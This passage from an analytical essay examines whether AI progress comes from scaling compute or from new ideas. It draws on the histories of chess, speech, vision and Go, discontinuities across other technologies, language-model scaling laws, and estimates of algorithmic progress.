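The progress was also gradual. AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI, reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* that chess programs were as good as weak human players by 1957 at the latest, so they took about 40 years to reach the world champion's level. Ideas and hardware contributed comparable amounts over that time, and neither produced a sudden leap past human players.

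### Speech and vision

Sutton's main example in speech recognition is a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants programmed in what they knew about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. A model contains the probability of moving from each state to the next and the probability that each state will produce a given acoustic signal. A program estimates these probabilities from recordings, then searches for the words that best account for a new recording.

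Statistical methods outperformed rule-based ones in speech recognition, and over several decades they came to dominate natural language processing. They used much more computation, as Sutton emphasises. But they also used a different model of speech, which more computation would not have produced from a list of rules about phonemes. Sutton's essay gives no figures to show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the computation.

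Computer vision is a better case for scaling. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li's group released ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Li recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", and that most researchers worked with tiny amounts of it. An annual contest to label the images began in 2010. Every team got at least 25% of the images wrong in the first two years. In 2012, AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, while every other team still got at least 25% wrong.

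AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that researchers had known for more than 20 years. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained its 60 million parameters on 1.2 million images using graphics chips. They also used a simpler response function for the artificial neurons, which sped up training, and a new technique that kept the network from memorising its examples. These changes helped, but most of the method was old and had needed far more data and faster chips to work well. Anyone who had dismissed convolutional networks in 2005 because of their results would have been wrong about the idea.

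AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet only three to six years ahead of the previous trend, depending on how one expresses the error rate, though researchers remember it as a sudden break. The estimate is weak because only two earlier contests define that trend.

### Go from AlphaGo to AlphaZero

After each player has made one move, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. This makes searching ahead much harder in Go, where it is also harder to write rules for scoring a position. Sutton writes that efforts to avoid search by using human knowledge proved "irrelevant, or worse, once search was applied effectively at scale". Effective search in Go required a new method, Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers adopted in 2006. The program plays out many partly random games from a position and concentrates on the moves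 that have turned out well so far. Programs using this method soon reached the level of a good amateur on a small board.

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. One, trained on the games of strong human players, proposed promising moves. The other estimated the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016.

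AlphaGo also used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov, by Thompson and colleagues' rough estimate. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier Go programs, according to Grace. Part of AlphaGo's lead over those programs therefore came from a rich company entering a field where nobody had spent much, but it is hard to say how large a part.

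In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a simpler version of AlphaGo. DeepMind removed the human games, the hand-designed descriptions of the board and the random playouts, and merged the two networks into one that suggests moves and predicts the winner. A search that starts from these suggestions usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The program plays against itself using this search, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the result of each game. The better network improves the next search, and the cycle repeats. After three days of this training, the program beat an earlier AlphaGo 100–0, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017).

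AlphaZero followed in December 2017. AlphaGo Zero had still used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value. AlphaZero did not use this fact, and the same algorithm learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. DeepMind still gave it the rules of each game, and used thousands of specialised chips to generate the games it learned from.

This sequence fits Sutton's lesson better than anything in chess, because at each step DeepMind removed human knowledge and the program improved. It fits the missing-insight view just as well, because a new way of combining search with learning took Go programs from below professional level to far above it in about two years.

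### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. As he remembered it, Hanson had thought that an AI system's architecture, or overall design, would matter less than accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries and played better without it. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead of everyone else, which Yudkowsky thought should not happen if progress depended on components from a whole industry.

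The speed also struck Yudkowsky. He had argued for rapid gains mainly in AI systems that improve themselves, but Go programs had quickly surpassed human players without doing so. He said he would have lost money betting against progress this fast.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. Hanson's defenders might reply that the real world contains many facts that self-play cannot supply and that take a long time to gather. He asked them to write that assumption down, so that people could watch for evidence against it.

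Hanson replied that the dispute had been about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that are superhuman at something, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more, and he doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed. In his experience, most real problems require complicated combinations of simple tools, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. He therefore thought that simple tools would never be enough by themselves, and he rejected the idea that the team that found the last one would gain an enormous advantage.

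Hanson was right that success at one game is little evidence of broad ability, but his reply is less convincing on accumulated knowledge. In Go, a learning method rediscovered in days what people had taken centuries to work out, and improved on it. This was possible because the program could generate unlimited practice games, each with a definite result, and few other activities allow this.

One commenter who leaned towards Hanson said they would change their mind if scientists came to agree that the brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems grew steadily more capable over a long period without growing more complex. Language models have since partly met the second condition, because one fairly simple design now handles a very wide range of tasks. This supports Yudkowsky's belief in compact designs, though not his expectation of a sudden jump.

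### How much computation it took to pass human players

Steven Byrnes has used AlphaZero as an analogy for how a new kind of AI might arrive. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes very little more. In a 2025 reply, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to quantify that additional work.

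Greenblatt measured playing strength in standard deviations, a unit of how widely players' abilities are spread. He assumed there are between 100,000 and a million Go players, which would put the best of them about 4.5 standard deviations above the median. He took a skilled player to be 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman program to be 7.5 above it, or 3 beyond the best human. The distance between the two is 5.5 standard deviations. He estimated that the program gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in training compute. The calculation is then:

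extra compute needed = 10^(5.5 ÷ standard deviations gained per tenfold increase)

This gives a factor of about 24 at the fast end and 560 at the slow end. Greenblatt's own summary was 30 to 300.

The rate comes mainly from AlphaGo Zero's training curve. Between hours 15 and 40, the program rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly above the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations for a little under three times the compute, which implies roughly 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt thought this rate was too fast. Timings within one training run can mislead, because developers change the training settings during the run and may choose a network size that doesn't suit the shorter period. The final AlphaGo Zero was larger and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels.

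Whether a factor of 30 to 300 means a sudden jump depends on how quickly developers can add compute. A company that already has the chips can pass through that range in days, as DeepMind did. If compute could grow only fourfold a year, the same increase would take about two and a half to four years. For AI systems in general, Greenblatt expected a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute around the level of top humans. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times the compute.

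Greenblatt also noted that chess and Go programs had played at human levels for many years before AlphaGo, partly with the help of human knowledge. Byrnes answered that today's language models correspond to those earlier programs, and that the new paradigm he expects corresponds to AlphaGo. If so, Greenblatt replied, language models should be able to automate a large share of human work before the new paradigm overtakes them. The world would then have changed a great deal before that happened, so the breakthrough would be less of a surprise.

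### What the four histories support

In all four fields, general methods that could use more computation beat systems that relied on built-in knowledge, although chess programs kept their hand-written rules for a long time. This is good support for Sutton's historical claim. But the winning methods in speech and Go were new to their fields, and the software gains in chess were about as large as the hardware gains. The histories therefore give little support to the idea that researchers can stop looking for new general methods. AlexNet comes closest to supporting it, but its designers still had to make some changes to the old design before it won.

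The order in which ideas and computing power arrived also varied. Convolutional networks were invented before the data and chips they needed were available. In chess, the hardware came first, and home computers in the late 1990s could have played better with better software. In either case, a researcher at the time could not easily have told whether ideas or computing power was missing.

Sutton also chose his four fields after the results were in, and he lists no case in which people gave a general method far more computation and got little in return. Without the failures, nobody can calculate how often the approach works. Grace warns of similar selection in studies of algorithms, since people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast, and recommends relying more on contests planned before the results were known. Grace adds that progress on things that are easy to measure will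 tend to overstate the progress people care about, a warning that applies to all four of Sutton's fields.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Christiano argued against a missing insight on the grounds that such jumps are historically rare. The largest attempt to check this is a survey of 38 technological trends by AI Impacts (2015), updated until 2021. For each new record in a trend, the researchers extended the earlier records as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years early the new record came.

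For example, the highest temperature at which any known superconductor conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it by nearly 60 kelvin, about 140 years of progress at the old rate.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* classes a jump of 10 to 100 years as a moderate discontinuity and a bigger jump as a large one. It calls a jump robust if the researchers judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend and was not just noise in poor data. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 events. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. The table lists these ten events with their likely causes, mostly following Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020).

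| Event | What jumped | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | The start of a century of pyramid building |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | The ambition of its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of short messages | A technology already in use on land crossed the ocean |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of short messages | It replaced the first cable, which had failed within weeks |
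| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | Germany wanted a weapon to frighten Paris |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Aircraft gained enough range to cross |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | A very busy crossing and a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | The discovery of nuclear fission |
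| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | Rockets gained enough range to cross |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | A new class of materials |

New scientific knowledge clearly triggered two of the ten jumps, nuclear weapons and the superconductor, and perhaps helped with the bridge. Most of the others depended on money, ambition or a technology that had improved steadily until it crossed a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster, but their speed could not affect the transatlantic record until one could fly the whole way. A careful observer could have predicted that jump and the missile's. Grace left open whether insights cause more jumps than the steady development of known methods does.

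Nuclear weapons are the closest match to a decisive insight. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, weight for weight, a jump that AI Impacts equates to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. By the time physicists understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth building at enormous expense, and the United States spent the equivalent of about $23 billion on it. The physics also has a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. But the bombs were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion than ordinary explosives.

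About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and on average these jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. Grace concluded that large jumps are more common than expected, though still not that common. These figures are at best an upper limit, because the researchers looked for trends in which they expected jumps. Many famous inventions did not cause a jump. Penicillin, for instance, produced no sudden fall in syphilis deaths.

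The frequency of large jumps also depended on what was measured. AI Impacts found 32 in 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but none in six trends that measured how well a product did its main job. General AI is closer to the second kind, though six trends are very few. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image labelling, had no jump of even ten years' progress. The survey did not include Go, the best example of a jump in AI.

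One of its findings gives more support to those who expect a new method to overtake scaling. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, it resembles Soares's picture of a new system on a steeper curve, and the jump itself may matter less than the faster progress that follows.

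## What scaling experiments measure

GPT-3's falling loss changed Gwern's mind partly because a study from January 2020 had predicted it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and looked for formulas that would predict their loss. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

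As long as the model was the right size for the budget and had enough text, loss fell as a power of training compute:

loss = (constant ÷ compute)^0.050

With a formula like this, multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. Halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute (2^20). The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude without any sign of bending.

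The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This fits Gwern's claim that a simple design is enough, although the study mostly compares transformers with other transformers. The few LSTMs it tested predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as the transformers did, but were worse at predicting later ones.

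Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their formulas had to fail. One formula predicted the loss from compute, and another gave the lowest loss possible with a given amount of text. At about 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a trillion parameters, the predicted loss fell below that minimum. They guessed that a model of this size might have extracted all the reliable information in text, but warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They had no solid theory of why the formulas worked.

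### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI called GPT-2 a "direct scale-up" of the first GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) explains why a program that only predicts text might learn to do other things. Web pages contain accidental demonstrations of many tasks. An English article may quote a French sentence and then translate it, and a model that can translate will predict the next words better. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Without any training on question answering, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems on one reading test, though those systems had learned from more than 127,000 examples.

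GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI increased the training text to 570 gigabytes. The model could also take in 2,048 tokens at once instead of 1,024. The training task stayed the same, and so did nearly all of the architecture, except that some layers now related each token only to a limited set of others. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) also describes substantial work on the data. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to the 570 gigabytes, removed near-duplicates, and trained the model on the better sources more often. GPT-3 was therefore largely, but not entirely, a bigger GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop soon afterwards found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came "merely from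 scaling".

Brown's team trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The loss followed Kaplan's power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure. To test for wider abilities, the team put a description of a task into the model's input, usually with 10 to 100 solved examples, and let the model continue the text. This method, called few-shot prompting, changes none of the parameters, so the model keeps nothing it picks up from the examples after the text ends.

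GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without a mistake. It got 80% of three-digit additions right but only about 10% of five-digit ones. Its developers searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found 17 of them. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1. Both findings suggest that the model was calculating the sums rather than recalling them. On analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, it scored 65%, against an average of 57% for applicants. When the developers inserted random punctuation between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the word 67% of the time.

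GPT-3 did poorly on other tasks. It could not reverse the letters of a word, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

GPT-3's results were still evidence against the view that scaling would produce nothing general. OpenAI had not trained the model for arithmetic, analogies or unscrambling words, yet it could do all of them to some extent. But the blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, doubted that much of this was new. On most of the standard tests, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a transformer 500 times smaller that developers had trained on examples of each task. The abilities might therefore have already been present in small models. A bigger model might mainly be better at guessing from the prompt what the tester wants, which would raise its scores just as being better at the task would.

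Nost also thought that prompting underestimated what any model could do, and in a later note pointed to a tuning method that got better results from GPT models. These are reasons to distrust comparisons of large and small models based only on few-shot scores. They apply less well to arithmetic, where the 13-billion-parameter model was given the same kind of solved examples and still got only about half of the two-digit sums right.

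### Chinchilla and the mistake in the recipe

Kaplan's study also recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly went further, building bigger and bigger models while keeping the text at around 300 billion tokens.

DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that Kaplan's advice was wrong. The team trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally fast, so ten times the compute should go to a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. Part of Kaplan's error came from how his team measured loss. Training changes the parameters a lot at first and then less and less, on a schedule that developers set in advance. Kaplan's team used the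 same schedule for all its models and measured their loss partway through. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was designed to end there, and this distorted the comparison between size and data. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, and the trend curves slightly as models grow.

Hoffmann's team summarised its results in a formula for a model with N parameters that has trained on D tokens:

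loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can foresee every word a writer will choose. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with fixed compute a developer can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other.

The constants had to be corrected too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from a graph in Hoffmann's paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28. The fitting program had also stopped too early, which one of the lead researchers at DeepMind confirmed. The stated margins of error were so narrow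 that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected fit, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

Hoffmann's practical advice still holds. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants implied about 70. The lower figure agrees with the two other methods Hoffmann's team used and with the model they later built.

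That model, Chinchilla, was a direct test. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Putting both models into the corrected formula gives these predictions:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
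| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also did better than Gopher on nearly all of 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection. DeepMind had also changed the training algorithm slightly, so the new balance between model size and amount of training text may not explain all of the improvement.

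The correction was a new idea, and it came from people whose whole aim was to scale known methods. According to the formula, a model restricted to 300 billion tokens would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters, nearly eight times as many as Gopher, to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. No number of parameters could have brought its loss below about 1.95. If developers had kept adding parameters without adding text, progress would have levelled off, and many people would probably have taken this for the limit of language models rather than a mistake in training.

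The new advice also removed most of the reason for the breakdown Kaplan had predicted, which came from training models on too little text. Gopher had already used about two-thirds of the compute at which Kaplan expected it. But data now mattered as much as compute. By Hoffmann's estimate, a trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion tokens, which makes Sutton's point about the limited supply of human text more pressing.

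Hoffmann's ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on far more text than the ratio gives, because a small model is cheaper to run.

### Skills that seem to appear suddenly

Loss could fall smoothly while a model's abilities improve very unevenly. Kaplan's team compared this to economic growth, which can be steady overall without showing which technologies are producing it.

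*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3's arithmetic is an example. The model with 13 billion parameters got most kinds of problem right less than 10% of the time, while the one with 175 billion could usually add and subtract three-digit numbers. Wei, Tay and colleagues suggested that further scaling might bring more such abilities.

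Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the way researchers score a test often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
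| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

Scores on a continuous measure might rise steadily from one model to the next while all-or-nothing scores stay near zero and then shoot up. OpenAI used all-or-nothing scoring for GPT-3's arithmetic. When Schaeffer's team replotted published results using continuous measures, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves, though they accepted that some jumps might be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows their suggestion to look inside the models with continuous measures, and still finds discontinuous behaviour.

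The reply convincingly describes what happens inside many models, but the jumps still matter because people often need the whole answer to be right. One false step invalidates a proof, and one wrong line can stop a program from running. A model's usefulness for long tasks can therefore rise quite suddenly even if its reliability at each step rises smoothly.

A sudden improvement in a future model would therefore not by itself show that somebody had found a decisive insight, and smooth loss curves do not rule out a sudden arrival of general AI.

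### How much ability a lower loss buys

Nost accepted most of Gwern's argument that falling loss leads to AGI, but not the assumption that each affordable reduction in loss makes models noticeably more intelligent. If making a model much smarter took a hundred more tenfold increases in compute, loss could keep falling as predicted without anyone ever building AGI this way.

In the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, the part of the loss above E falls by about a third when compute rises tenfold and the developer divides it well between model size and training text. For Chinchilla, this part was only about 0.157 of a total of 1.97, so ten times the compute would lower the total by less than 3%. Kaplan's formula, which had no term for randomness, would have predicted a drop of 11%. Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 1.3% in predicted loss but were nearly eight points apart on the exam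 questions, so the small drop doesn't mean that progress was nearly over in 2022.

It is also hard to tell how much further loss can fall. The original fit put E at 1.69 and the corrected one at 1.82, a difference almost as large as Chinchilla's remaining gap. The corrected figure still has a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of that gap. Nost raised the possibility, which these experiments can't exclude, that the abilities people care about most lie in the last sliver of loss above E, where a developer could hardly measure them.

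In 2021 nost expected larger models to be useful but "banal", and no smarter in any important way than GPT-3. Models have since far exceeded that expectation, reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But those models had reasoning training as well as pretraining, so their success is not a clean test of whether lower loss alone would have been enough. Believers in scaling can count reasoning training as just another way to use compute, while believers in missing insights can count it as one of those insights, which arrived gradually.

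E measures how unpredictable text is, including details such as the name a novelist chooses for a character, and has little to do with how well a model reasons. The formula doesn't show which abilities a model still lacks when its loss is above E, because loss is an average over all tokens and a hard step in an argument may affect only a few of them.

Learning on the job is further from what these experiments measured. Kaplan's team averaged the loss over passages of 1,024 tokens, and the model's parameters did not change during the test. A model could do well on this measure and still be unable to remember next month what it learned at work today. With few-shot prompting, GPT-3 could pick up a simple task from examples, but only while the examples stayed within its 2,048-token context window. If continual learning is the missing ability, as Sutton and Javed believe, then loss could keep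 falling as predicted without any progress toward it.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Reasoning training needs its own scaling curves, because it rewards correct answers instead of minimizing loss on text. The largest early attempt to produce them was *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), in which Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the success rate with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then faster, then flattens towards a ceiling. They could predict the results of a single 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part.

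Many of the choices that developers argue about mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but the ceiling itself varied between training recipes. Someone who had tried only one recipe and watched the curve flatten could not have known whether reinforcement learning had reached its limit or a different recipe would go higher. Training ever larger models on 300 billion tokens would have produced a plateau open to the same misreading.

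The curves also describe success on problems whose answers a computer can check. They are better evidence than pretraining loss about whether a model can solve a hard mathematics problem, but they don't measure whether it could do a job in which nobody knows for months whether a decision was right.

### What a curve for one method can show about another

Researchers fit a scaling law to results from one family of methods. They can use it to forecast how a larger transformer will perform if developers train it in much the same way, and these forecasts have been good. The data contain no information about a method that nobody tried.

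Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future models and training methods should try to raise the exponents they measured, which are below 0.5, the value that theory suggests for some simpler cases. Suppose a new method only matches transformers at today's scale, but its exponent for the reducible part of the loss is twice as high. To reach a loss for which transformers would need a million times more compute, the new method would need only a thousand times more. This is the case Soares describes when he says that a new system may be on a steeper curve.

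A steeper curve might also be hard to notice at first, because a method can be worse at small scales and better at large ones. Neural-network chess programs, for example, are weaker than conventional ones on a 1990s PC but can beat them on modern machines. Researchers usually test new ideas on small models, where they would see only the unpromising part of the curve. Comparing two known methods is also hard. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

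The curves contradict the prediction that transformer loss would stop falling within the range that OpenAI and DeepMind tested. They don't rule out a method with a steeper curve, but that isn't evidence that one exists. Someone still has to find it, and in the meantime transformers keep improving and become harder to beat.

A good theory of why scaling laws exist could show whether the exponent depends on the method or on the data, but there isn't one yet. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, write that explanations from first principles are still limited even in simple settings. They analysed a toy model that predicts each word from the one before it, and derived curves of the familiar shape from a few words being very common and most being rare. If something similar holds for real language models, the exponent may depend largely on the text,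 and a new architecture trained on the same text might lower the curve without making it much steeper. But their model represents words by fixed random numbers and doesn't learn better representations, which are one of the main things a new method might improve.

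## Studies that separate new ideas from added compute

Language modelling has already changed its main architecture once, when the transformer began to replace the LSTM in 2017. Researchers can still train both, so they can partly test whether a new architecture can make a scaling curve steeper. Several groups have used this change and others to estimate how much of the progress in language models came from new ideas and how much from added compute.

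### A common unit

Researchers usually measure a new method's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match it. Suppose the old method needs 10^18 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.0 and the new one needs 2 × 10^17. The gain is 5. If reaching a loss of 3.5 takes 10^20 FLOP with the old method and 5 × 10^18 with the new one, the gain rises to 20, so it is scale-dependent. If the gain had stayed at 5, a test on a small model would have shown the new method's full benefit.

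By Kaplan's formula, a gain of 10 lowers a model's loss by only about 11%. Gains multiply, at least in theory, so researchers usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. If one idea has a gain of 10 and another a gain of 1,000, their combined gain is 10,000, and the second idea gets three-quarters of the credit.

Some ideas have no finite gain, because the old method's loss levels off above what the new method can reach and no amount of compute will close the gap. The sufficiency claim is that every idea AI still lacks has a finite gain, however large. The missing-insight view requires at least one idea whose gain is infinite, or so large that nobody could ever supply the extra compute. Researchers who compare two methods at the same level of performance can't measure an infinite gain, so their studies will always find that compute could have replaced every idea they cover.

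### The 22,000-fold estimate

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a figure that later researchers set out to explain. They collected published and new results for 231 language models on two standard sets of text. They then took Hoffmann's formula for loss and multiplied each model's parameters and training tokens by factors that grow every year, to represent better methods. The growth rates that best fitted the results implied the eight-month halving time, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

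If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000. (Later researchers usually quote the figure for 2012 to 2023.) Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same years. Together, the two would equal a 22-billion-fold increase in compute, and the added compute would account for roughly 60% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also used a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. With this method, they attributed 60% to 95% of the progress to bigger models and more data, and the rest to better algorithms.

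They called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000, and the data could not distinguish better algorithms from better text. They also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho called this assumption "clearly false" and wrote that correcting for it might make the true growth rate up to nine times slower.

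The study gave little information about which ideas mattered, except for the transformer. Ho's team estimated its gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A gain of 7.2 is about a fifth of the 22,000 on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. But the team assumed that switching to a transformer always lowers the loss by the same percentage, so the estimated gain hardly changes with scale. It was 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^25 FLOP.

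### Taking the modern recipe apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

| Change from older to newer practice | Gain on its own |
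|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each block of the network, not after it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for updating parameters (AdamW in place of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to represent the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| A newer response function for the artificial neurons | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for slowing down the updates | under 1.05 |

The gains from separate improvements don't multiply as the theory predicts. Gundlach's team built a "retro" transformer with four of its components changed back to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient by the team's main method and 2.7 times by another. The team explains the shortfall by comparing the old components to a Model T engine, which may run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other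 parts don't fit it. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

At this scale, the complete modern transformer had a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM. Including other people's estimates for improvements that the team didn't test raised the total to about 76-fold. These improvements include better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which divide parts of a network into many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. The total was still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

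### A gain that grows with compute

To find out whether larger models would close the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text. They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9, and fitted a curve to the part above it:

LSTM: loss above 1.9 = 39.7 × compute^−0.067

transformer: loss above 1.9 = 86.2 × compute^−0.093

The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. The transformer's gain was 7.9 when both designs had a loss 3.4 above the minimum, and 29 when both were 2.5 above it. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the gain was about 77.

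The modern transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.093, and the LSTM had one of 0.067. To keep up with a transformer that gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM therefore needs about 24 times as much (10^(0.093/0.067)), so the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the changes after 2017 shifted the curve a little without making it much steeper. A transformer trained with plain gradient descent also had nearly the same exponent.

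This is evidence against the idea that the exponent depends only on the text, since the LSTMs and transformers learned from the same text. It is also the best example so far of the steeper curve that Soares had in mind, though the new curve differed from the old one more by pulling away from it than by starting in a different place.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly what a notable model used in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360:

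| Source of the gain | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with a transformer, trained by Kaplan's recipe | 352 | 72% |
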